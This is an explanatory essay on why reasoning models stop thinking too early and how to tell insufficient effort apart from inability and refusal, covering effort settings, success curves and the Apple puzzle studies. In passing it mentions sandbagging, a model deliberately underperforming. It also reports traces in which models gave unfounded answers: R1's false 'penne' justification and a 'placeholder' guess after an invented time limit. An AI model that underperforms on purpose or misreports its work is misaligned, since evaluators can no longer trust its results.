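# Insufficient reasoning effort: when an AI model could solve a problem but does not think hard enough

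## How reasoning models spend effort on a problem

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives a final answer. The amount of reasoning varies widely between problems. Sometimes a model stops too soon and fails a problem that it would have solved by working longer or more carefully. This failure is insufficient reasoning effort, and to an observer it looks much like inability.

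An early and unusually clear possible example of insufficient effort comes from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *PhD Knowledge Not Required*, Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025) gave R1 and several other models 594 word puzzles from a US radio programme. They allowed R1 up to 32,768 tokens per attempt (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). One puzzle asks for a five-letter word of two syllables that becomes a five-letter word of three syllables when its middle letter is replaced by the one before it in the alphabet. R1 tried words such as "cabin" and "bread", rejected them, wrote "No. I give up." and ended its reasoning. It then told the user that the answer was "penne" and "penné", saying that the middle "n" had become an "m", although "penné" contains no "m". The pair does not appear in its reasoning.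 According to the programme's transcript, 370 listeners had sent in the right answer.

R1 ended its reasoning here before reaching the token limit. It wrote "I give up" on 142 of the puzzles. Across the models whose reasoning the team could read, most attempts used fewer than 20,000 tokens, which would leave more than 12,000 unused under a limit like R1's. We can't tell from a single trace whether R1 would have found the word if it had kept going, or would have kept rejecting candidates until it ran out of tokens.

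### The reasoning trace and the token budget

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) divides a reasoning model's output into a reasoning phase and a solution phase. In the reasoning phase, the model writes a reasoning trace in which it breaks the problem into pieces, tries approaches, checks results and corrects itself. In the solution phase, it writes the answer meant for the user. In open models such as R1, a special marker token ends the trace, and the model normally generates it the same way as any other token. A model "decides" to stop thinking when it generates this marker as the next token instead of more reasoning, such as another line of algebra.

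Most providers of commercial models hide the trace. OpenAI bills developers for reasoning tokens and reports how many a request used, anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands, but does not show the text. Anthropic and Google offer summaries. Outsiders can therefore measure how much a commercial model reasoned but cannot read what it wrote. Studies that depend on reading traces rely heavily on models whose traces are visible.

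The token budget is the most tokens a model may spend on a problem. The model can stop anywhere below it, so a model with a budget of 100,000 tokens may answer after 800. Google's developer documentation page *Gemini thinking* describes the output limit as a hard cutoff that doesn't change how much thinking the model allocates. Raising such a limit prevents truncation but doesn't by itself make a model reason for longer. If the limit is too low, the model can run out of tokens in the middle of its reasoning, and the developer pays for a response with no visible answer. OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they first experiment with its reasoning models.

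Models also fail in the opposite way, by not stopping. On 50 of the radio puzzles, R1 reached its limit in at least one attempt without producing the end marker. On the two worst puzzles, it did so in five of ten attempts, and when Wu and colleagues raised the limit to R1's full 128,000-token window, two of ten attempts on each still did not finish. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in two small Qwen models, which kept reasoning on some prompts until the evaluators cut them off at 32,000 tokens. The evaluators suspect that the smallest Qwen models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs, since the larger ones stop much more reliably.

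The number of tokens a model uses can also differ from the number a problem needs. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) gives the example of a question about a person's age ten years from now, whose correct answer is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens. To test what it would have answered earlier, the experimenters copied the trace up to a chosen point, then added the end marker and a prompt for the final answer. The forced answer was 112 at 256 tokens and 109 at 512, and the rest of the trace only confirmed the second answer. The experimenters imposed these cutoffs, so the example doesn't show a model choosing to stop early. But a model that did stop at 256 tokens, with thousands still available, would have answered incorrectly when another 256 would have been enough to correct the error.

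Trace length is only a rough measure of useful work, though. *Concise-9B* (2026) tracked the current answer of Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, at regular intervals as it reasoned under a 32,000-token budget. On two sets of problems, 54% and 64% of its reasoning tokens came after the answer had stopped changing for good. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, about 59% of the tokens came after the model had settled on that answer. A long trace can contain a lot of checking that doesn't change the answer, so its length doesn't show that the model reasoned carefully.

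### Why reasoning models exist, and why length helps

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes the recipe that DeepSeek published for R1. The model attempts mathematics and programming problems, and a computer checks the results, using a symbolic mathematics program to compare answers or a set of tests to run the code. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, with a further reward for putting the response in the right format. Training then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the kinds of attempt that earned a reward more likely. No one grades the reasoning trace itself. DeepSeek tried using the intermediate steps as a training signal and reported that this did not help. Rewarding final answers was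 enough for the model to learn to write out steps, backtrack and correct itself. This basic reward does not take the length of the response into account, although developers can add a term that does.

Longer reasoning helps because a model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so more tokens give it more computation. The model can also reuse intermediate results it has written down, and it has more chances to notice errors. On the radio puzzles, R1 answered 36% correctly, against 11% for DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek derived it from. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 45% with extended reasoning and 18% without it. The Claude comparison is cleaner because both scores come from the same model.

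Longer reasoning stops helping after a point. Accuracy on the puzzles levelled off at around 10,000 tokens for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and somewhat later for R1, but well before 20,000. Past a certain length, the models stopped proposing new candidate words and went back over old ones. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) finds that each problem has a best reasoning length for R1, beyond which performance declines. One explanation, which *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises from earlier work, is that every step carries some chance of error and the errors accumulate. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself attributes the problem to the model's limited capacity for attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text. The models in the puzzle and R1 studies are now old, so the specific numbers probably don't apply to current ones.

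In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 113 mathematical problems, most of them unsolved, and found that incorrect attempts were longer on average than correct ones for every model they compared. GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting averaged 18,400 tokens when right and 39,900 when wrong; DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 24,700 and 63,000. It is more likely that harder problems lead to both longer attempts and more failures than that longer thinking makes a model worse. The relation between difficulty and length is not always that simple, since *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports reasoning traces that shrink again on the hardest puzzles. Testing whether more effort helps requires changing only the effort while keeping the model and the problem the same.

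### Effort settings and adaptive thinking

By late 2026 the main providers all offer an effort setting, which changes how much a model reasons and acts without changing its weights. Anthropic's guide to its setting, *Effort*, lists five levels. OpenAI and Google use similar names for their levels, and each of their models supports a subset of them.

| Provider | Control | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
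| OpenAI | reasoning effort | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | varies by model; medium on GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic | effort | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high on most models; medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| Google (Gemini 3 series) | thinking level | minimal, low, medium, high | varies by model; medium on Gemini 3.8 Flash |

The providers recommend the lower levels for simple or urgent requests and the higher ones for difficult reasoning and long tasks. With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic added an effort selector to its chat application, so ordinary users can choose a level too. A lower setting also uses up their allowance more slowly.

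None of these levels corresponds to a number of tokens. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google describes its levels as relative guidelines in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*. Google had earlier let developers specify a number of thinking tokens for its Gemini 2.5 models, but warned in an older version of *Gemini thinking* that a model might overshoot or undershoot that number. The meaning of a level also varies between models. Anthropic tells developers that a given level doesn't produce the same amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Claude Sonnet 5, and that they should rerun their own tests.

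Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the value of the effort setting becomes part of the prompt. The model reads it along with the user's request and responds as it was trained to. Plain words in the prompt can have a similar effect. When a particular turn needs more reasoning, Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding." to the message.

The effort setting works together with adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model decides whether and how long to reason. It may answer a simple factual question immediately, with no reasoning trace, but reason at length about a tricky piece of debugging. Adaptive thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI and Google describe their models as adjusting to the difficulty of the request in much the same way. Even at the top setting, Claude can skip reasoning when a request only passes back the result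 of a tool, and Anthropic notes that thinking per request tends to decrease as a conversation grows.

The user sets a general level of effort, and the model estimates how much each request needs. If that estimate is too low, the model can reason too little about a hard problem even when the effort setting is high and almost all of the budget is unused.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to do things such as read files, search and run programs, and looking at each result before it acts again. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, point out that an agent's effort setting affects not only its reasoning trace but also how much it plans, how many tools it calls and how heavily it checks its own work. Anthropic applies its setting to every token the model produces, including tool calls. At lower levels, Claude makes fewer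 calls and combines several operations into one. Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, when working from a long agent prompt.

An agent can therefore put in too little effort even when none of its reasoning traces is short. It might reason at length about a bug in a file that it never opened, or write a plausible fix and not run the tests. It must decide both when to end each stretch of reasoning and when to declare the whole task finished. The output limit does not directly correspond to either decision, since with Anthropic's models it applies to each request separately, and one task may involve dozens of requests.

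### One attempt or several

Language models usually pick each token with some randomness, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers therefore report success in more than one way. The success rate on a single try is pass@1. Success in at least one of *k* tries is pass@k. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

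Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of about 65%. Mean@k is the average over the *k* attempts, and it estimates the single-try success rate with less noise than one attempt would. In their study of effort settings, Sun and colleagues made ten attempts at each competition mathematics problem and four at each question in a graduate-level science test. They used pass@k to decide whether a question counted as solved and mean@k to measure overall performance. They ran each agent task only once per effort level because repeating long attempts is expensive. Wang and colleagues mostly gave each model a single attempt at each mathematical problem.

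Whether a model "could have" solved a problem depends on how its ability is measured. R1 scored 36% on the radio puzzles, compared with 61% for OpenAI's o1, but it reached o1's accuracy with ten samples per puzzle. So R1 could produce many of the answers it missed on a typical attempt. It could also usually recognise a correct answer, picking it in 90% of 242 cases when shown one correct and one incorrect answer of its own.

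But pass@k also counts correct answers reached by luck. Someone guessing at random among four options would get a given question right at least once in four tries about 68% of the time. Ten separate attempts of 3,000 tokens also differ from one continuous attempt of 30,000, in which the model can build on its earlier work or stay stuck in the same mistake. A high pass@k therefore shows that the model can produce a correct answer, but not that it would do so reliably by reasoning for longer.

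There are three possible explanations when a model stops reasoning with budget left and gives a wrong answer. The model may be making a tradeoff, stopping when a better chance of success no longer seems worth the extra tokens. It may have learned in training to stop early and carried that habit over to problems that need more reasoning. Or it may be limited by its capability, stopping because it cannot make good use of further reasoning or cannot tell that its answer is wrong.

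## What separates insufficient effort from inability and refusal

To tell which failures these explanations apply to, we need to know what would have happened if the model had kept working. We can't learn that from a single trace, such as the one in which R1 gave up on the word puzzle.

### The success curve

Let *e* be the effort a model puts into a problem, measured for now in reasoning tokens, and let *B* be its token budget. The success curve *p*(*e*) is the probability that the model answers correctly with effort *e*. Each model and problem pair has its own curve.

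A failure is inability if *p*(*e*) stays near zero at every effort up to *B*. It is insufficient effort if *p* is low at the effort the model spent but high at some greater effort within *B*. It is refusal if the model declines the task for a reason other than difficulty. More effort then makes no difference, but giving permission or framing the request differently restores success.

Suppose a model has a budget of 32,000 tokens and two problems with these success curves:

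| Effort (tokens) | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 8,000 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 32,000 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

If the model stops at 2,000 tokens on both problems, it will almost always fail both, A from inability and B from insufficient effort. Repeating the short attempts barely helps to tell the two apart, because the chance that all ten of ten attempts fail is 82% on A and 60% on B. One attempt at each problem with 32,000 tokens would usually be enough to tell them apart.

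"Low" and "high" need thresholds, and these are somewhat arbitrary. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, the model would solve problem B at most 40% of the time, which is well above zero but far from reliable. In such a case, giving the curve is better than forcing a label on the failure.

The curve describes what happens when only the effort changes. Attempts that happened to be long, like those Wang and colleagues compared, can't show this. An experimenter has to cause the extra effort, for instance by raising the effort setting, asking the model to think hard, or blocking the marker that ends the trace. None of these methods is perfect. For example, blocking the end marker may make a model ramble when a higher effort setting would have made it go back and check its algebra.

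### Many tries and one long try

A 5% chance of success, repeated in 40 independent tries, gives

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87

So if the model made 40 short attempts at problem B, it would get at least one right answer about 87% of the time, although each attempt would have only a 5% chance of being right. The 40 attempts would use 80,000 tokens, well over the budget. Sixteen attempts would fit into 32,000 tokens and produce at least one right answer 56% of the time, compared with 90% for a single 32,000-token attempt. On problem A, where more effort doesn't help, 40 attempts would still produce at least one right answer 55% of the time.

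Retrying also requires a way to pick out the right answer. This is easy if a computer can check a proof or run a program against tests. A model combined with such a checker and many retries can be fairly reliable even though the model alone is not. Without a checker, the usual method is a majority vote. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, tried this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Single attempts were right 80% of the time and used about 6,400 tokens, while a vote over 48 attempts was right at least 90% of the time and used about 308,000. Voting worked because the model was already right on most attempts. If only 5% of attempts are right, the vote will go to a wrong answer unless the wrong answers are so scattered that none reaches 5%.

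### Ability as success if the model tried

On the conditional analysis of ability, a philosophical view that goes back at least to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, you are able to do something if you would do it if you tried. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts this idea to AI, proposing that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A model counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. To have the capability, there must be some set of background conditions, such as a prompt wording and a sampling method, under which the model reliably succeeds across many instances of the task when it tries.

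The clause about trying excludes coincidences. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever it is asked, and then asks for 23 + 34. The output is correct, but the model has not added anything. Harding and Sharadin propose a test for such cases. A model that is adding should change its answer when 23 is changed to 24, but not when the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus". An evaluator discards the outputs that fail the test and measures how often the model succeeds on the rest.

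This account handles refusal well. Models trained with human feedback not to write hate speech write much less of it, although some prompts can still draw it out. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly leaves the capability in place and changes how often the model tries. An evaluator would discard a refusal, so it would not count against the model's ability. Prompting a model to reason step by step instead raises its chance of success when it does try.

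A model that declines to look for a security flaw in a program will have a success rate of zero at both 2,000 and 32,000 tokens, just as it would if it couldn't find the flaw. But if the model finds the flaw in nine attempts out of ten once the user explains that the program is their own, the earlier failure was a refusal. So before evaluators conclude that a model lacks an ability because its success rate doesn't rise with effort, they should check that this is still true when the model has permission. They should compare the results at equal effort, since permission may also lead the model to work for longer. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, is harder to identify than an open refusal because the model's work may look like an honest failure.

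This test has a limit. Harding and Sharadin consider a hypothetical model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to try to write hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but they think we would want to say it had lost the ability. They suggest counting only the actions practically available to the agent, an amendment borrowed from the literature on human abilities. Changing the permission or framing would not reveal a difference between refusal and inability in such a model.

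### When trying has degrees

In this procedure, an output either counts as a try or doesn't, and a hasty attempt at problem B can count as easily as a patient one because both are directed at the problem. The account treats effort as one of the background conditions. In Harding and Sharadin's running example, Kevin may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries, and the time he gets to look at each vase is a condition of the test, like the lighting in the room. A capability requires only that *some* set of conditions makes success reliable, so a model that reliably solves problem B with 32,000 tokens is able to solve it, even if it fails with 2,000.

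I think that is the right verdict on the model's ability, but it leaves out an odd feature of the failure. A reasoning model largely determines how long it thinks about a problem, whereas the examiner decides how long Kevin may look at a vase.

Everyday speech treats trying as a matter of degree. *Are you trying?*, a post on a philosophy blog, gives the example of a parent whose spouse has told them to phone a teacher that day. The parent calls once, doesn't get through and doesn't try again. The spouse complains that the parent didn't even try, and one reasonable reply is "yes I did, but not very hard." If trying has degrees, the single conditional "it would succeed if it tried" becomes a series of conditionals, one for each level of effort. The success curve is that series with a probability of success attached to each level. A failed attempt then shows only that success is unlikely at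 the effort the model spent. A claim that a model "can" solve a problem is incomplete unless it specifies how much effort the model would need and how reliable the result would be.

Abilities can also be unreliable, which complicates the distinction. In *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, Storrs-Fox (2023) discusses an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who is able to hole a short putt but sometimes misses. A professional golfer misses less often, so her ability is less fallible. Storrs-Fox rejects the share of tries that fail as a measure of fallibility, because the ability to try can itself be fallible. In one of his examples, Emma always manages to take a red sugar ball if she tries to, but a mental slip occasionally stops her from trying, so counting only her tries would wrongly class her as infallible.

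Something similar can happen with problem B. Suppose the model reasons for the full 32,000 tokens in one run out of ten and stops at 2,000 in the other nine. Its overall success rate is

0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135

An evaluator who counts only the long attempts will report 90%, while one who counts every attempt will report 13.5%, which is what a user gets. The gap shows how much the model loses by stopping early, and an evaluator needs both figures to see it.

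### Hard cases for the definition

With unlimited computing power, almost every problem is solvable in principle. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of writing any answer a real model could write, yet it would be silly to credit it with a mathematician's abilities. A model could also solve the five-letter word puzzle by brute force, but there are about 11.9 million strings of five letters, and R1 had 32,768 tokens. This is why the definition requires reliable success within a stated budget. With a larger budget, some cases of inability become cases of insufficient effort, so any claim about either needs to include the budget.

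Hints are harder to interpret, because they can supply knowledge as well as prompt more work. In one of the AIME problems that Chen and colleagues used, the task is to find the area of a rectangle inside a circle, and the key step is to show that one side is twice as long as the other. If a user reveals that fact and the model then succeeds, we learn little about whether it would have found the step by itself. "Please think hard before responding" supplies no knowledge about the problem, since a user could attach it to any problem. "Your answer is wrong, try again" falls in between. It contains no mathematics, but the model learns from it that its answer is wrong, which it may have been unable to work out. A fair test would give the same instruction after both right and wrong answers.

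The success curve may also fall as effort rises. Suppose a model's success rate on a problem is 0.05 at 2,000 tokens, 0.90 at 8,000 and 0.40 at 32,000. A model that stops at 2,000 has put in too little effort, because the definition requires a high success rate somewhere within the budget, not necessarily at its end. A model that continues to 32,000 and fails has put in too much. People have the same trouble with some tasks. Dunkle (2025), in *Difficulty, effort, and ability*, gives the example of Ina, who is trying to meditate and gets further from her goal the harder she tries. In another of Dunkle's examples, Federica strains for hours to bend a spoon with her mind, and her success curve is flat, like the one for problem A.

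If a user sets the effort low and the model fails a problem that it would solve at its high setting within the same budget, the failure still counts as insufficient effort, but the user's choice may explain it. Harding and Sharadin separate a model's general abilities from those it has in a particular deployment, and a low setting can remove an ability in the deployment while leaving the general one intact. But the setting isn't always responsible. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of reasoning task. On arithmetic the number of reasoning tokens hardly changed, and they concluded that the setting works more like an upper limit than a dial. Their tasks were fairly easy, though, and Chen and colleagues found that higher settings did improve the larger model's accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level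 science. To find out whether a low setting caused a particular failure, one has to rerun the problem at a higher setting.

A model may also stop because it has wrongly judged the problem to be easy. This is also insufficient effort if longer work would have succeeded. The model lacks the ability to estimate the problem's difficulty, but it could still have solved it.

The hardest case to classify is a model that would succeed if it reasoned for longer but that nothing can induce to do so. Storrs-Fox discusses a human version from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Celia is so horrified by red sugar balls, which remind her of blood, that she can't even try to take one. She would succeed if she tried, but most philosophers deny that she is able to take one. Similarly, a model can't reach the high part of its success curve if no prompt, setting or other change at the time of use makes it keep working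 productively. Retraining might fix the problem, but Harding and Sharadin treat a retrained model as a new model. Its success would be only indirect evidence about the old one, though the evidence would be stronger if very little retraining was enough.

### Whether "effort" is the wrong word

One could object that "effort" and "trying" are human terms that don't properly apply to a program that generates tokens. A person making an effort has to overcome tiredness, boredom or discomfort, but nothing in a language model obviously corresponds to that strain, and the model performs about the same computation for each token whether the problem is hard or trivial. Some researchers also doubt that a long trace reflects hard work. Hu and Wang describe a study by Vankov and colleagues, who saw gpt-oss-120b write long traces for problems as simple as 2 + 2 and suggested that the length may be learned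 verbosity.

Hu and Wang's own results count against the simplest form of this view. They compared easier and harder versions of arithmetic problems, such as sums of two numbers and sums of three. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models produced longer traces for the version that people find harder. Trace length therefore follows difficulty, at least in arithmetic, though this doesn't show that the extra tokens helped.

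The better reply is that the definition needs only a counterfactual: the same model, given the same problem, would have answered correctly if it had reasoned for longer. We can say that a pan of water would have boiled with five more minutes on the stove without supposing that the water was trying. Harding and Sharadin likewise write of their own term that "nothing hinges" on whether a model's behaviour really deserves the name "trying". The counterfactual can also be false. If a model's reasoning trace has no effect on its answers, making the trace longer will not change the success rate, and none of the model's failures will count as insufficient effort.

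The objection is reasonable against words like "lazy". Calling a model lazy suggests a motive, such as wanting to avoid work, and a success curve provides no evidence about motives.

### Effort and the number of tokens

So far, *e* has been a number of tokens, which is easy to count but only roughly measures useful work. Chen and colleagues propose a measure based on the model's internals instead.

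A language model computes each token in a series of layers (gpt-oss-120b has 36) and normally uses only the last layer's output to choose the token. An experimenter can also convert the output of any earlier layer into a prediction, and so see how the prediction changes from layer to layer. The prediction for a word like "and" often settles in the early layers, while the prediction for a number after an equals sign may keep changing until near the end. Chen and colleagues take late settling as a sign that the model did more work on that token.

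They compare each layer's prediction with the final one by means of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. For token *t* and layer *l*, call this difference *D*(*t*, *l*). The token settles at the first layer where the difference falls to a threshold *g* or below:

*c*(*t*) = the smallest *l* for which *D*(*t*, *l*) ≤ *g*

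In the main experiments *g* is 0.5. A token counts as a deep-thinking token if it settles in roughly the last 15% of the layers, which in gpt-oss-120b means layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in the whole output:

deep-thinking ratio = (number of deep-thinking tokens) / (total number of tokens)

The team tested the measure on eight model variants and four sets of mathematics and science questions, with 25 responses to each question. They sorted the responses into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and calculated the correlation between the ratio and accuracy across the groups, which averaged 0.687. When they sorted by token count instead, the average was −0.594, so longer responses tended to be less accurate.

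These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Each correlation is based on only five points. The groups also appear to mix easy and hard questions, so the negative correlation for length may largely reflect hard questions leading to longer responses. Preferring shorter responses would also give a correlation of 0.594, not far below the new measure's.

Two gpt-oss-120b responses to the rectangle problem illustrate the difference between length and useful work. In one, the model set up coordinates, found that one side was twice the other, and reached the correct answer, 293, in 3,725 tokens. In the other, it wrote 27,724 tokens, got lost in the algebra, remarked that its time was limited, although the prompt had set no time limit, and gave 207 as a "placeholder". The deep-thinking ratio was 19.0% for the correct response and 13.9% for the wrong one.

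However, the ratio doesn't measure the total amount of deep thinking. Multiplying each ratio by the response's length gives about 700 deep-thinking tokens in the correct response and about 3,850 in the wrong one. By that count, the model worked more than five times as hard on the attempt that ended in a guess. The guess is also a problem for Harding and Sharadin's test. If rewording the question would have changed the answer of 207, an evaluator would have to discard it as not a real try, even though the model spent more than 27,000 tokens working on the geometry.

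The deep-thinking ratio also cannot replace *e* in the success curve. When Chen and colleagues raised the effort setting of gpt-oss-120b, accuracy rose but the ratio fell. They suggest that at higher settings the model spreads its computation over a longer trace, so each token needs less revision, and they warn against comparing ratios between models or settings. The ratio is also useful early in an attempt. They used it to pick the more promising half of 48 attempts, then took a vote among those. On AIME 2025, this gave 94.7% accuracy when they judged each attempt by its first 50 tokens, compared with 94.0% when they used the whole text. The model has barely begun an attempt after 50 tokens, so the ratio may reflect whether it has started well more than how hard it goes on to work.

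For most purposes, then, an experimenter has to vary the effort setting or the length of the trace and see whether the model succeeds, though neither is the same as careful work. How effort is measured matters even more with agents. If an agent has never opened the file that contains a bug, another 20,000 tokens of reasoning may not improve its chance of fixing the bug, while opening the file might take a few hundred tokens.

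## Whether models stop thinking too early on hard problems

The best-known evidence that reasoning models give up on hard problems comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. The paper varied the difficulty of puzzles and let the models set their own effort. Models reasoned for longer as the puzzles got harder, but past a certain difficulty they reasoned for less, although they were mostly well below their token limit. The paper also reported wrong answers, and most of the rebuttals that quickly followed explain only those, not the drop in reasoning.

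### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The team chose puzzles with a few simple rules and a size that an experimenter can increase. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles it. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line, which takes (*n* + 1)^2 − 1 moves. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks.

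The team ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, and OpenAI's o3-mini at medium and high effort. Claude and the DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each size. A simulator replayed the moves, and any illegal move made the attempt a failure.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell as the puzzle got larger, then collapsed to about zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was nearly always right with five disks (31 moves). R1 was right 18% of the time with eight disks (255 moves) and almost never with nine. The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles got larger, but began to use fewer close to the point where accuracy collapsed. This drop was most pronounced in o3-mini and milder in Claude.

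The first mistake usually came early, typically around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks. The team also tested two of the puzzles with a complete solution procedure in the prompt. The models only had to carry it out, but the collapse still came at about the same puzzle size.

These results don't yet show insufficient effort, because the team never forced a model to reason for longer on the puzzles where its reasoning had become shorter. The closest test compared o3-mini at two effort settings, and its accuracy collapsed at both. Claude and R1 also failed the largest puzzles when given more attempts.

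### Answers too long to write out, and puzzles with no answer

The most widely circulated rebuttal was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model. Its main objections were that the full list of moves can be too long for the token limit, that models say they are cutting the list short for this reason, and that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution.

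Lawsen later called the reply a joke filled with errors, according to the news site The Decoder. A social media thread, *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (2025), quotes Lawsen's later explanation that the reply was "intended as obvious satire" but looked much like papers that people submit in earnest. Some readers found out late, including Shin (2025), who had discussed the reply at a machine-learning journal club as the work of Anthropic researchers and published a correction in November. The reply's arguments could still be correct, though, and they are easy to check.

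The first version of the reply assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at each step of its reasoning. On that assumption, 64,000 tokens run out between six and seven disks, close to where the models really failed. Models don't work that way, as several commenters pointed out, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. Writing the list once, at about 10 tokens per move, takes far less:

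| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Tokens to list them once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

So the limit makes a correct answer impossible with 13 disks or more, and also with 12 if the model writes the list in both its reasoning and its answer, as the prompt asked. It can't explain failures at eight or nine disks. Lawsen concedes in the corrected version that the collapse comes well before the limit, and the Apple team has since dropped the sizes above 12 disks.

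The second objection is that models choose to shorten their answers. The evidence is an output, captured by a Twitter user, in which a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen suggests that models misjudge how much room they have and stop too soon. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they mostly got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though in too few trials for a firm result. The blog post *One bad apple* describes a similar informal trial in which Claude, given the 15-disk prompt, wrote a program, ran it and saved all 32,767 moves to a file.

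These trials show that the models can produce the procedure, a standard programming exercise, but not that they can carry out 255 steps by themselves without a mistake. The Apple team analysed only responses that gave moves in the requested format, and an illegal move at position 50 is an error rather than an attempt to save space. Abbreviation therefore explains few of the wrong answers at eight or nine disks.

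A model's reasoning trace can shrink on harder puzzles even if the model hasn't given up. The study counted the tokens in the trace, not those in the answer, and Lawsen notes that on large puzzles models tend to go straight to the final list. A model that works through 31 moves in its trace, but leaves them for the answer when there are 1,023, will have a shorter trace on the larger puzzle. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, goes further. In comments quoted by The Decoder, Chan calls the fall in tokens a sign of good judgement, because a model that would probably make errors over thousands of manual steps is right to look for another method.

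But models avoiding long lists can't explain the whole pattern. *The Illusion of Thinking* reports a rise and fall in reasoning effort in most of the twelve combinations of three models and four puzzles, and only three of the twelve involve the Tower of Hanoi. The other puzzles have short answers. The models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and at Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24.

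The third objection is correct. With a boat that holds three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original study marked models wrong for not finding one. The Apple team has since restricted its analysis to smaller puzzles. The impossible puzzles explain the zero scores at those sizes, and perhaps some short traces too, if a model quickly worked out that there was no solution. They don't explain the failures with three pairs, where Claude typically made its first mistake at the fourth move.

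Accumulating errors may explain the collapse in accuracy better than any of these. If a model gets each move right with probability *q*, independently of the others, its chance of writing a flawless list of *m* moves is *q*^*m*. R1's 18.2% accuracy with eight disks corresponds to *q* ≈ 0.9933. With the same *q*, the model would succeed 43% of the time with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten, so accuracy could collapse without any change in the model's reasoning.

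The Apple team replies that R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. But a model that always picks its most likely token can still pick a wrong one, so this result doesn't rule out accumulating errors. Claude made its first mistake sooner with 12 disks (before move 50) than with 10 (around move 100), which is better evidence against a constant error rate. Whether or not the rate is constant, accumulating errors would explain only the wrong answers, not why the model writes a shorter trace.

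### The same puzzles with Gemini

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) split the Tower of Hanoi into smaller requests so that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have to give one long answer. Each request asked for a fixed number of moves, starting from the position the previous one had reached, with ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of the answer wasn't the main obstacle.

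Total token use fell at eight disks and above, but this measure is misleading because a run that goes wrong at the first request ends there and uses few tokens. The team therefore prefers the average number of tokens per request, which also fell once the puzzle was too hard for Gemini to solve. They infer that the model implicitly recognises a hopeless task and puts less effort into it. This is possible, but an average over the first few requests of a failed run isn't strictly comparable with an average over a complete solution.

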